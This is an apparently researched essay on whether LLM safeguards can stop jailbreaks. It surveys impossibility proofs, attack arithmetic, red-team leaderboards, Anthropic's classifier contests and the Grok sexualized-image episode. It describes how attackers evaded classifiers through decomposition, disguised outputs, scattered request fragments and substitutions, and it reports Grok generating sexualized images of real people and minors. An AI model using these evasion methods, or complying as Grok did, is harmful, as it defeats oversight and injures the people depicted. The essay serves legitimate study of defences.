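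Their experiments used Llama 2 chat models and traits such as agreeableness. Since nobody knows how to extract a real "bad source" from a model, they fine-tuned a copy to show the opposite trait and used that instead. Text from the copy changed the original model's behaviour within a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. They estimated that β was about five times larger in the safety-trained model than in the version without such training. They conjecture that this training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

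The theorem assumes that a model contains a whole source of bad text, which stays bad after any prompt and stays distinguishable from the good source sentence after sentence. People sometimes leave out most of these assumptions and say that a prompt can elicit anything a model has a nonzero chance of producing, which would include almost any string of words. Wolf and colleagues did not show that a commercial model contains such a source for, say, ransomware. Their main guarantee also covers only the next sentence, and a working program is much longer than that. It applies to a model on its own, with no classifier screening the prompt and no one monitoring the account.

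### Checks on meaning

A company that can't train a behaviour away can still check the text going in and out. Glukhov and colleagues studied checks that judge text by its meaning, starting from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves in some given way. Since chatbots write programs, no check can correctly sort all the code they might write into malicious and harmless. Glukhov and colleagues concede that this doesn't strictly apply to real systems, whose memory and outputs are finite.

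Glukhov and colleagues' next argument does apply to finite text. A disguised message means the same as the original to a reader who can undo the disguise. Suppose the model can apply any disguise a user asks for, and the check cannot determine which ones that user can undo. Any output could then be a forbidden text in disguise, and a check that treated every text and its disguises alike would have to allow everything or nothing. But the proof covers only checks on outputs. It leaves out checks that read a model's activations and checks that also read the user's instructions, which might detect the disguise being arranged.

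A user can also obtain harmful content by asking for harmless parts in separate conversations and assembling them. A check that reads one conversation at a time will find nothing harmful in any of them. This method helps experts much more than novices, because the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues give an extreme example: every forbidden text consists of letters, which a model may freely output, but only someone who already had the text could put them in order. Anthropic partly addresses the problem by reviewing an account's conversations together, though a user can weaken this defense by using several accounts.

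*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce every possible text, a perfect check exists exactly when some algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids. If no algorithm can, every check makes infinitely many mistakes. Those mistakes can still be very rare in ordinary use, and Amer and colleagues prove that the theorem sets no minimum on the average error. If the model's outputs have a maximum length, a perfect check exists in principle even for these policies, but no general method can construct one for every length. They recommend that policymakers specify a tolerated error rate for a stated use and adversary, because a flat ban on an effect may be impossible to enforce exactly.

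Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters that are much faster than the model they protect. Most filters are, because a large one would add cost and delay to every reply. Their proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are messages that take a set amount of computation to open, with no shortcut. Given any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, they can construct a model and a supply of harmful prompts for it. No filter much faster than the model can tell these harmful prompts from the innocent ones, because only the model has time to open the puzzle.

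The weak point is that the researchers chose the model, one that looks for these puzzles and obeys what it finds inside. They acknowledged that it "may exhibit contrived behavior". The 2026 version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, argues that real models also have odd modes of behaviour, and that an outside filter should work for any model. This is a fair warning about filters in general, but it doesn't prove that the filter on a particular product fails. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the theorem.

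They prove a similar result for output filters, even slow ones, but that result concerns harms that neither the model nor the filter can compute, such as the long-term effects of a business plan. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. Much of what companies forbid probably falls between those cases.

Of these three sets of results, only the one by Wolf and colleagues directly concerns what training can do to a model. Glukhov and colleagues and Ball and colleagues prove limits on checks placed around a model. Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI system's judgment has to be part of the same system as its intelligence, which is, if anything, a reason to put more effort into training. Later impossibility arguments include *The Defense Trilemma*, which concerns wrappers that alter prompts, and *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), which starts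 from Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof.

### A thousand tries

The practical case for the security view rests on simple probability and needs no theorem about language models. Even a high block rate offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. Suppose a system blocks each forbidden request independently with probability 99.9%. The chance of at least one success is then about 1% in 10 tries, 63% in 1,000 and over 99% in 5,000.

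This is why monitoring and closing accounts matters. If the provider closes an attacker's account after ten tries, the attacker's chance of success stays at 1%. To hold an attacker with 1,000 tries to the same 1% by training alone, the developer would have to cut the failure rate from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000. How much closing accounts helps depends on how hard they are to replace, because an attacker who can open a hundred new ones gets the 1,000 tries back.

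The same arithmetic applies across all of a product's users, so a failure too rare to appear in testing may turn up soon after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes that developers track how close a deployed model has come to an unwanted behaviour and use that to forecast how much longer the risk will stay low.

Real attempts are seldom independent. The table compares measured success rates on Gray Swan's prompt-injection tests with the rates expected if attempts were independent, calculated from the success rate of a single attempt against each model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.5, and Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the rest.

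| Model | Single try | Number of tries | Measured | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

In every row, repetition helped the attacker less than the simple formula predicts. One likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose that 1% of requests succeed on one try in ten and the other 99% never succeed. The average success rate per try is again 0.1%, but after 1,000 tries at each request, only 1% of requests have succeeded, instead of the 63% the formula predicts.

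Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a milder version of this pattern in jailbreak data covering 159 harmful requests and several leading models. The formula for independent tries fitted each individual request well. The average success rate across all requests rose much more slowly, because a few requests had an extremely low chance of succeeding on any one try. The exception was a small Llama 3 model, which had no such very hard requests.

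Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. People learn from refusals, so their hundredth try may be much better than their first. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can also share it with others, who then succeed almost at once. But the provider can patch a technique after seeing it.

A long run of failed attacks is only modest reassurance. If 6,000 independent tries all fail, the true success rate is probably below 0.05%, but only for more tries of the same kind. Willison (2026) said that a run of 6,000 failed prompt injections gave no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. A change of setting can matter just as much. VentureBeat reported that one attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment, but succeeded on 17.8% of single tries when the model was operating a graphical interface without added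 safeguards.

### What the model cannot know

*AI safety is not a model property* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2024) argues that even a model nobody could jailbreak would help some people do harm, because it often can't tell what its answer is for. The main example is phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary note about a deadline. The malicious part is in the link or attachment, which the model can't see, so it could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are about general biology.

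They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, close to where the damage would happen. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses. They also consider it much easier to catch misuse afterwards than to prevent it in the model. An analyst can take time to review hundreds of requests from one account and sometimes compare them with an attack that has taken place, whereas the model has to decide on each request immediately. But they admit that there is no reliable evidence of how well such monitoring works, because companies disclose so little about it.

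This claim differs from the claim that jailbreaks are inevitable. Narayanan and Kapoor called jailbreaks "potentially fixable" and were writing about misuse that doesn't require a jailbreak. They made exceptions for outputs that are harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children, which a model should learn to refuse. Intimate images of adults are a middle case. A model can't tell whether the person shown has consented, but many developers have decided that refusing all nudity is acceptable, though refusing to write any emails would not be.

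Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way don't help. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor did not consider training useless. In their examples, the answer depends mostly on how much harmless use a developer would have to refuse along with the harmful use.

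### Defence in depth and the cost of a bypass

Defence in depth works best when the safeguards fail for different reasons. The model understands a request better than a small filter does, but a user can persuade it to break its rules. Monitoring is slower than either but can examine weeks of activity.

Some limits can even be exact. Amer and colleagues prove that software can perfectly enforce a ban on a list of actions if it observes every action of a running program and can stop each one, even though no check can always tell from a program's text whether it will attempt a banned action. A shop that doesn't want its chatbot to issue refunds can block the refund command, which prevents the refund even if a customer persuades the model to try. This works for actions that engineers can list in advance, but not when the text itself is harmful.

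According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company did not expect perfect resistance, so it tried to make any jailbreak either narrow or very hard to find, and relied on monitoring to catch the ones that worked. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days for the same reason.

The emphasis on effort is also the best reply to the impossibility theorems. A proof that some jailbreak exists doesn't show how much work it takes to find. An attacker could in principle guess the key to any encrypted message, but a modern 128-bit key would take on the order of 10^38 guesses, so nobody counts this as a flaw. The formula of Wolf and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because it gives the length of a prompt, and a short prompt can be hard to find, just as a short password can. They built their own prompts with full access to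 an open model.

Providers can make attacks more expensive without improving the model. If 0.1% of tries succeed and each costs one cent, an attacker needs 1,000 tries on average and spends $10. If the provider also closes the account after every ten tries and a replacement costs $5, the attacker needs about a hundred accounts, which brings the total to about $510. *TRACE* (2026) scores defences by dividing the attacker's average spending per request by the success rate and comparing the result with that for an undefended model. The defence in this example would score 51. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend before finding a universal jailbreak.

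The comparison with encryption is limited, because cryptographers have good reasons to believe that no one can find a key much faster than by brute force, and there is no comparable theory for language models. An estimated cost therefore holds only for the methods that testers tried, and a new idea could make a $510 attack almost free. The cost also has to be high relative to what the attacker stands to gain. A few hundred dollars may deter a curious user, but not a criminal gang that wants ransomware.

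Schneier, a security expert, considers prompt injection impossible to prevent "in the general case" but says developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The share of attacks that succeeded within 15 tries fell from 5.5% with Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% with Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks in 129 browser tests, months after OpenAI said the problem might never be fully solved.

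Every measure that makes attacks harder also has drawbacks for the provider. A filter as capable as the model would close the gap that Ball and colleagues exploit, but it could nearly double the computing needed for every reply. Anthropic acknowledged that keeping data for 30 days carried "real costs" with its customers, and a wider safety margin blocks more harmless requests. A company has to decide how many of these drawbacks to accept long before it reaches any mathematical limit.

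## The case that the gaps follow developers' choices

Testers find some companies' models much harder to break than others, and rules on some subjects much harder to break than rules on others. A limit common to all models can't by itself explain these differences. Some of those testers conclude that restrictions fail mostly where a developer has put few resources into them or prefers to sell a permissive product. They base this on comparisons of subjects, companies and forms of access at about the same time, when every developer could draw on much the same research.

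### Five hours or ten minutes

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) described two years of attacks on leading models by a team at AISI, which recorded how long it needed to find a universal jailbreak. One model took about five hours for requests about biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about half an hour and others about five hours. Davies called time a rough metric, and it depends on who is attacking and which tricks they already know.

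The comparison within one model is stronger evidence, because a single company's model was about thirty times quicker to break on some subjects than on another. Neither the model's general intelligence nor a weakness common to all learned systems can explain that gap. Davies attributes it to companies' dedicated work, such as separate classifiers and extra training, on a narrow set of requests. The subject itself may also matter, since a narrow field like biological misuse is easier to define for a classifier than "other harmful content", and a strict filter on it inconveniences fewer people.

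Some people had expected smarter models to resist better, because they would understand when someone was tricking them. Davies checked this with data from a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, plotting each model's robustness against its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The R² was 0.097. R² measures how well a straight line through the points predicts one quantity from the other:

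R² = 1 − (variation left over around the line) / (total variation).

The line therefore accounts for 9.7% of the variation in robustness, a correlation of about 0.31. More capable models did a little better, but a model's GPQA score is a weak predictor of how hard the model is to jailbreak. A company can't count on its next model resisting jailbreaks just because it is more capable.

The statistic doesn't identify what accounts for the other 90%, and neither axis of the plot measures spending. Luck and the flaws in GPQA, which Davies acknowledged, both contribute, and R² is also low when the models have similar abilities. Davies's claim that "effort and investment" drove the improvement rests more on what the team saw while working with the companies, including a rise from ten minutes to over seven hours between two models released six months apart.

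Safeguards have improved much less for models whose weights are public. An attacker can remove such a model's refusals, as Arditi and colleagues did, and run it without any classifier or account monitoring. FAR.AI, an AI research nonprofit, used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, to write many of the harmful requests for its test of commercial models. It also had open models rate the requests, because commercial ones often refused. Developers choose whether to publish the weights, but the weakness that follows is closer to a technical limit.

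### The same attacks on four models

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* is the most direct comparison between companies. In June and July 2026, FAR.AI tried the same attacks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half asked for specific technical details, and the rest were broader and more openly harmful.

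The testers split known jailbreaks, most of them public, into 67 building blocks. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
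|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The cost is what an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would spend, on average, trying random combinations until one proved universal. About one in 16 combinations was universal for Grok and one in 56 for Gemini. For cyberattacks alone, the cost for Grok was $24. FAR.AI could calculate only a lower bound for the other two models. When 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate is probably below 0.3%, but it could be zero, in which case an attacker would never find a working attack this way, however much they spent.

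Three automated graders had to agree before an answer counted as a success. Compared with people's judgments of 600 answers, they wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every request would score only about 76%, barely above the threshold for a universal jailbreak. In biology, where the graders missed 33%, the same attack would score below it. The counts of universal jailbreaks are therefore probably too low. They also leave out any technique that unblocked only half the requests in every field. But grading errors of this size can't explain a gap between counts of 385 and zero.

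FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), concludes that "security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." It argues that every weakness the testers found belonged to a known class of attack, and that other developers already ran publicly described defences against it. The conclusion is hard to dispute for these attacks, because two companies blocked ones that two others let through. Lack of money probably doesn't explain Google's result.

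Grok's record also suggests that xAI worked on some subjects and not others. Ten expert attacks were universal in biology against Grok 4.3, and none were against the newer Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so. Making the models more capable evidently didn't do much to make them more secure. In August 2026, the security vendor F5 Labs gave xAI's most capable model 45.20 on its own security index, compared with 70.28 for Grok 4.3.

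Still, FAR.AI measured resistance to attacks and only inferred the effort behind it. Anthropic and OpenAI may also have been better prepared for this kind of test. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that FAR.AI had found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and worked with both companies to reduce them, though letting outsiders attack a product is itself a form of investment. And since all 360 requests were harmful, the scores don't measure how many harmless questions each company blocks to get its result.

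### Grok's image editor

Grok's image generation is also the best-documented example of a permissive product. In August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" designed to produce sexual material, as TechSpot reported. In late December it added a one-click feature for editing images. Grok has a public account on X (formerly Twitter), the social network that xAI owned. Users asked the account in plain words to undress the people in photographs or put them in bikinis, and it posted the results publicly. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

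Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million between 31 December and 8 January. The reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of these images, one to detect women and one to classify whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

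The better-known figure of about three million comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which studies online hate and disinformation. The Center took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok made in the 11 days to 8 January, and its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualized. Applying that proportion to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in that time gives 3,002,712, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

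With a sample that large, chance hardly affects the result, but the definition does. The Center included men and children and counted any picture of a person in revealing clothing, such as underwear or swimwear. A third estimate, from AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), used a similar standard and found people in minimal attire in 53% of more than 20,000 Grok images.

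Later accounts often claim more than these studies found. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) refers to millions of nonconsensual images, but AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) notes that the Center had not said how many people had consented. The estimate for children is even less certain. The Center found 101 sexualized images of likely children in its sample and scaled them up to 23,338. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports this as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats the middle of the range as a minimum and assumes that every image meets the legal definition. Even at the low end of the range, the abuse was on a very large scale.

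X at first relied on its rules and on penalties for users. A spokesperson said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 8 January X began allowing only people who paid for certain features to create images through Grok's account, which greatly reduced the number of images. The next week it stopped all users, including paying ones, from using the account to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also promised to block such images of real people wherever they were illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

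Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualized images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on 15 January. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters later found Grok making sexualized images even when users said the subject had not consented.

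### What users bypassed and what nobody had blocked

Most of these pictures probably involved no jailbreak. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reported that Grok typically refused to show nudity but complied with requests for revealing clothing. Indicator described Grok putting a bikini on the corpse of a woman whom an immigration agent had killed, and accepting a request to add a swastika bikini to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor. xAI could have prevented these by prohibiting such pictures and enforcing the rule, without improving adversarial robustness.

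Grok did seem to restrict nudity, since users on Telegram exchanged tips for getting results that it would not give on a plain request. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found that people had used Grok's separate app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, but the finding does not show whether they had to get around a restriction.

Sexualized pictures of children in swimwear are harder to classify. X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, so its stated policy prohibited at least some of these pictures, yet the generator produced them on request. An attack success rate would mislead here because it would measure the strength of a safeguard that in many cases did not exist.

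Whether xAI chose this or neglected the problem is in dispute. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to press reports of internal documents that Vergnolle cites. The service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users late that year. Vergnolle concludes that the company removed its guardrails or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. In November 2026 Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, alleging that Grok's safeguards were intentionally weaker to attract users. Oregon's attorney general called the missing safety measures "a feature, not a bug". SpaceX responded with a long statement about protecting children. xAI has continued to hold users responsible. In July it sued one of them over such images while facing lawsuits over Grok itself, as Mike Masnick reported on Techdirt.

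The speed of the fix is better evidence than the accusations. X stopped its public account from making most bikini edits about two weeks after the surge began, so a technical obstacle is unlikely to have prevented it from doing so before launch. X left the app and website open when it restricted the account, which also looks like a decision.

### The cases in Britain and the European Union

Regulators are examining whether X considered the danger in advance. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted the company on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom (2026) listed the duties in question, which include assessing the risk of illegal content before any significant change to the service and taking appropriate steps to keep such content from people in the UK. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

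In February Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The UK's Online Safety Act applies to a chatbot only if it lets users interact, provides search or produces pornography, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains. The investigation therefore concerns X and what people could see there, and much of what Grok does elsewhere may fall outside it. Ofcom's researchers planned to test X and Grok in February and March, using accounts they controlled.

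Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) states that on 14 October the regulator narrowed the case to X's duties about illegal content and that it is making no findings for now on X's duties to protect children from harmful content. Ofcom had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, a problem unrelated to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it. The case remains open, and Ofcom planned another update before the end of the year. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and hear X's response before it decides. Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs on 20 October that the regulator hadn't known what Grok did "with nudification" until it investigated, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

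The European case is even more directly about foresight. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission announced that it would examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). One duty at issue is to send the Commission a risk assessment before launching features that could critically change the platform's risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

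The Commission was still investigating on 3 December, the week an EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new ban when it had not yet enforced its existing rules. If X never assessed the risk, as its reports suggest, that would be more direct evidence of neglect than of intent. Neither regulator has yet decided whether X broke the law.

### Well-funded safeguards that still fail

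Safeguards also fail at companies that spend heavily, which is a difficulty for this view. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An attacking model made hundreds of thousands of attempts without expert help. An answer counted only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, confirmed that it was harmful. Claude Opus 4.8 produced 1,315 confirmed harmful answers, Fable 5 produced 620 and Fable 5.1 produced 1,282.

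Fable 5 was one of the two models for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. This is compatible with the Anthropic study's results because the tests measured different things. FAR.AI counted techniques that unblocked most of a field, and tested only fields where developers have invested heavily. The Anthropic study counted single answers across a wider range of harms. It also included adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes its approach after seeing each reply, and these accounted for most of the remaining successes. FAR.AI left them out because of their cost. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, acknowledges the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible test.

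A defender of this view could reply that Anthropic hadn't spent enough on the other categories. That may be true, but the explanation can't be tested if every failure counts as proof of too little effort. One testable prediction is that heavily protected subjects take much longer to break than neglected ones in the same model. AISI's figures, five hours against ten minutes, support this. The stronger claim, that enough investment would prevent jailbreaks altogether, has no such support, since Davies's team had broken every model it had tried. Fable 5.1 complicates both claims. It produced about twice as many harmful answers as Fable 5, but those totals don't show whether Anthropic loosened its safeguards on purpose or weakened them by accident.

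Barton-Cooper and Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that researchers consistently find ways around even significant safeguards, although companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. Security can still be called a choice if the choice is how much work an attacker must do. Davies expects attacks to become more complex wherever determined people keep trying, so a company that wants a jailbreak to still take five hours will have to keep paying for new defences.

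## Whether added defences hold against determined testers

Anthropic has published the running costs of one such defence, Constitutional Classifiers, and the results of paying outsiders to attack it. The company has rebuilt these safety classifiers several times since January 2025, and comparing the versions gives a fairly good idea of how much the extra work helps.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

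The "constitution" lists, in ordinary language, what users may and may not get help with. For chemical weapons, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of rules that allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests about both allowed and forbidden subjects, along with answers. Other models translate and paraphrase these examples, disguise them with known jailbreak techniques, or invent new attacks. Anthropic then trains the classifiers on all this text and a stock of harmless conversations. If a new danger appears, staff can edit the list and generate new examples.

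The first version had two classifiers. One checks the user's prompt. The other checks the answer as it is generated and estimates, after every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, software cuts the answer off. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. The output classifier helps with this weakness because it keeps checking until the answer ends.

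To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs paid searches for security flaws. About 183 actively took part. For a prize of up to $15,000, they had to find a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team used a language model with a checklist to grade the answers, and counted an answer if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. They estimated from usage logs that testers spent about 4,720 hours, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417.

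None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the team required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. Many of the best reports succeeded more by exploiting the scoring checklist than by evading the classifiers. Some testers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others produced answers that scored points because they were very long. One apparent complete success came from a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

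Sharma and colleagues argue that partial success is worth much less to an attacker than it sounds, because making a weapon takes many steps. Their best tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions across all reports. If a project has ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer to each, the chance of getting all ten is

0.6^10 ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker has no other source. Someone who can look up a missing step elsewhere will do better.

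The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. Anthropic then built a more lenient version that guarded only against chemical weapons. This version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to computing costs. People had attacked the prototype for thousands of hours, but the lenient version faced only automated attacks, which used jailbreak techniques left out of the classifiers' training. It blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% for a model with safety training alone.

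The team also measured how much each layer contributed, using a random tenth of the prompts from the contest. A model with no safeguards gave harmful answers to about 16% of them and a safety-trained model to about 14%. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. Safety training made little difference, but testers had written these prompts to get past a safety-trained model, so the comparison understates its effect.

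### Reading the question and the answer together

A year later, another Anthropic team attacked the two-classifier design again. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two classes of jailbreak that got past it. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material and has the model assemble them. In the other, the model writes its answer using substitutions that make sense only to someone who has seen the prompt. Both exploit the fact that one classifier checked only the question and the other only the answer.

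Disguises of this kind also make the model less useful to an attacker who gets through. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the science questions in GPQA Diamond correctly, but it answered only 32.3% correctly under one of these attacks and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the team because it suggests that somebody could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

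Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks each answer together with its prompt. Glukhov and colleagues' proof about disguised outputs doesn't cover such checks. In new contests, testers had eight questions, and the team counted a technique as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew out answers to more than five of them in at least half the usual detail. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in the two-classifier version. Four of these yielded answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Testers found two in the exchange classifier, one of which yielded all eight answers and took 100 hours. The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing.

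Two changes then brought the cost down. The first was to have a cheap classifier read everything and pass only suspicious exchanges, about one in ten, to a better one. The cheap classifier doesn't block anything itself, so engineers can make it very suspicious without annoying users. The second change replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, which is a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model has already computed:

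score = w · a + b.

Here a is the list of the model's activations from all layers at a given token, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Software averages the score over neighbouring tokens so one odd word doesn't stop an answer. The weights define a direction in the model's activations, much like the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found, but engineers use this one only to detect harm, not to change the activations.

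Probes take very little compute. For one open Google model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Probes also make different mistakes from separate classifiers, so using both catches more than using either alone. In the final version, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier. For those, the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

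| Version | Computing cost (two classifiers = 100) | Real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Testers' queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The defence has clearly become much cheaper to run. If the two-classifier version cost about as much as its 2025 predecessor, the final version adds less than 1% to the computing bill.

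The improvement in false positives is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of 2025, but their two-classifier version refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop came before the new design. These percentages also cover all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons, so scientists are likely to see more refusals. Sharma and colleagues noticed a larger rise in refusals on chemistry questions, and the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

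The evidence that the final version resists attack better is the weakest of the three. If it were as vulnerable as the two-classifier version, 198,000 queries would be expected to turn up about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, and testers would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The guarded model also changed between contests, and the questions and prizes changed partway through. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and nobody found a technique that got it to answer all eight questions. That is encouraging, but the contest on the plain two-stage version also ended without one, and experts outside the contest then found universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

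### Forty times the effort

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the most direct measure of how much harder jailbreaking has become. The institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, and timed how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak that made each model comply with a high share of requests about biological misuse. The earlier system took ten minutes and the later one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. Once found, the two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

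Part of that ratio comes from luck. The tester broke the first system with a vulnerability that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the second. If the first developer had blocked that public vulnerability, the ten minutes might easily have become hours. AISI doesn't name the systems, and one pair of measurements can't establish a steady trend. The seven hours also don't include the tester's years of practice, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

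Still, the change from copying a public jailbreak to having to invent a new one matters, because far fewer people can invent one. AISI credits this change to several layers of defence that developers added, including OpenAI's deliberative alignment, Constitutional Classifiers, and faster fixes for known jailbreaks. AISI saw much less progress outside biology.

The institute's own experts still broke every system they tested, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a comparable model without safeguards. Seven hours is one working day for one person, which a government or a well-funded group could easily spare, while someone acting alone and without the skills might give up. AISI sees the benefit of the added defences mainly as a delay, which gives governments and companies time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available.

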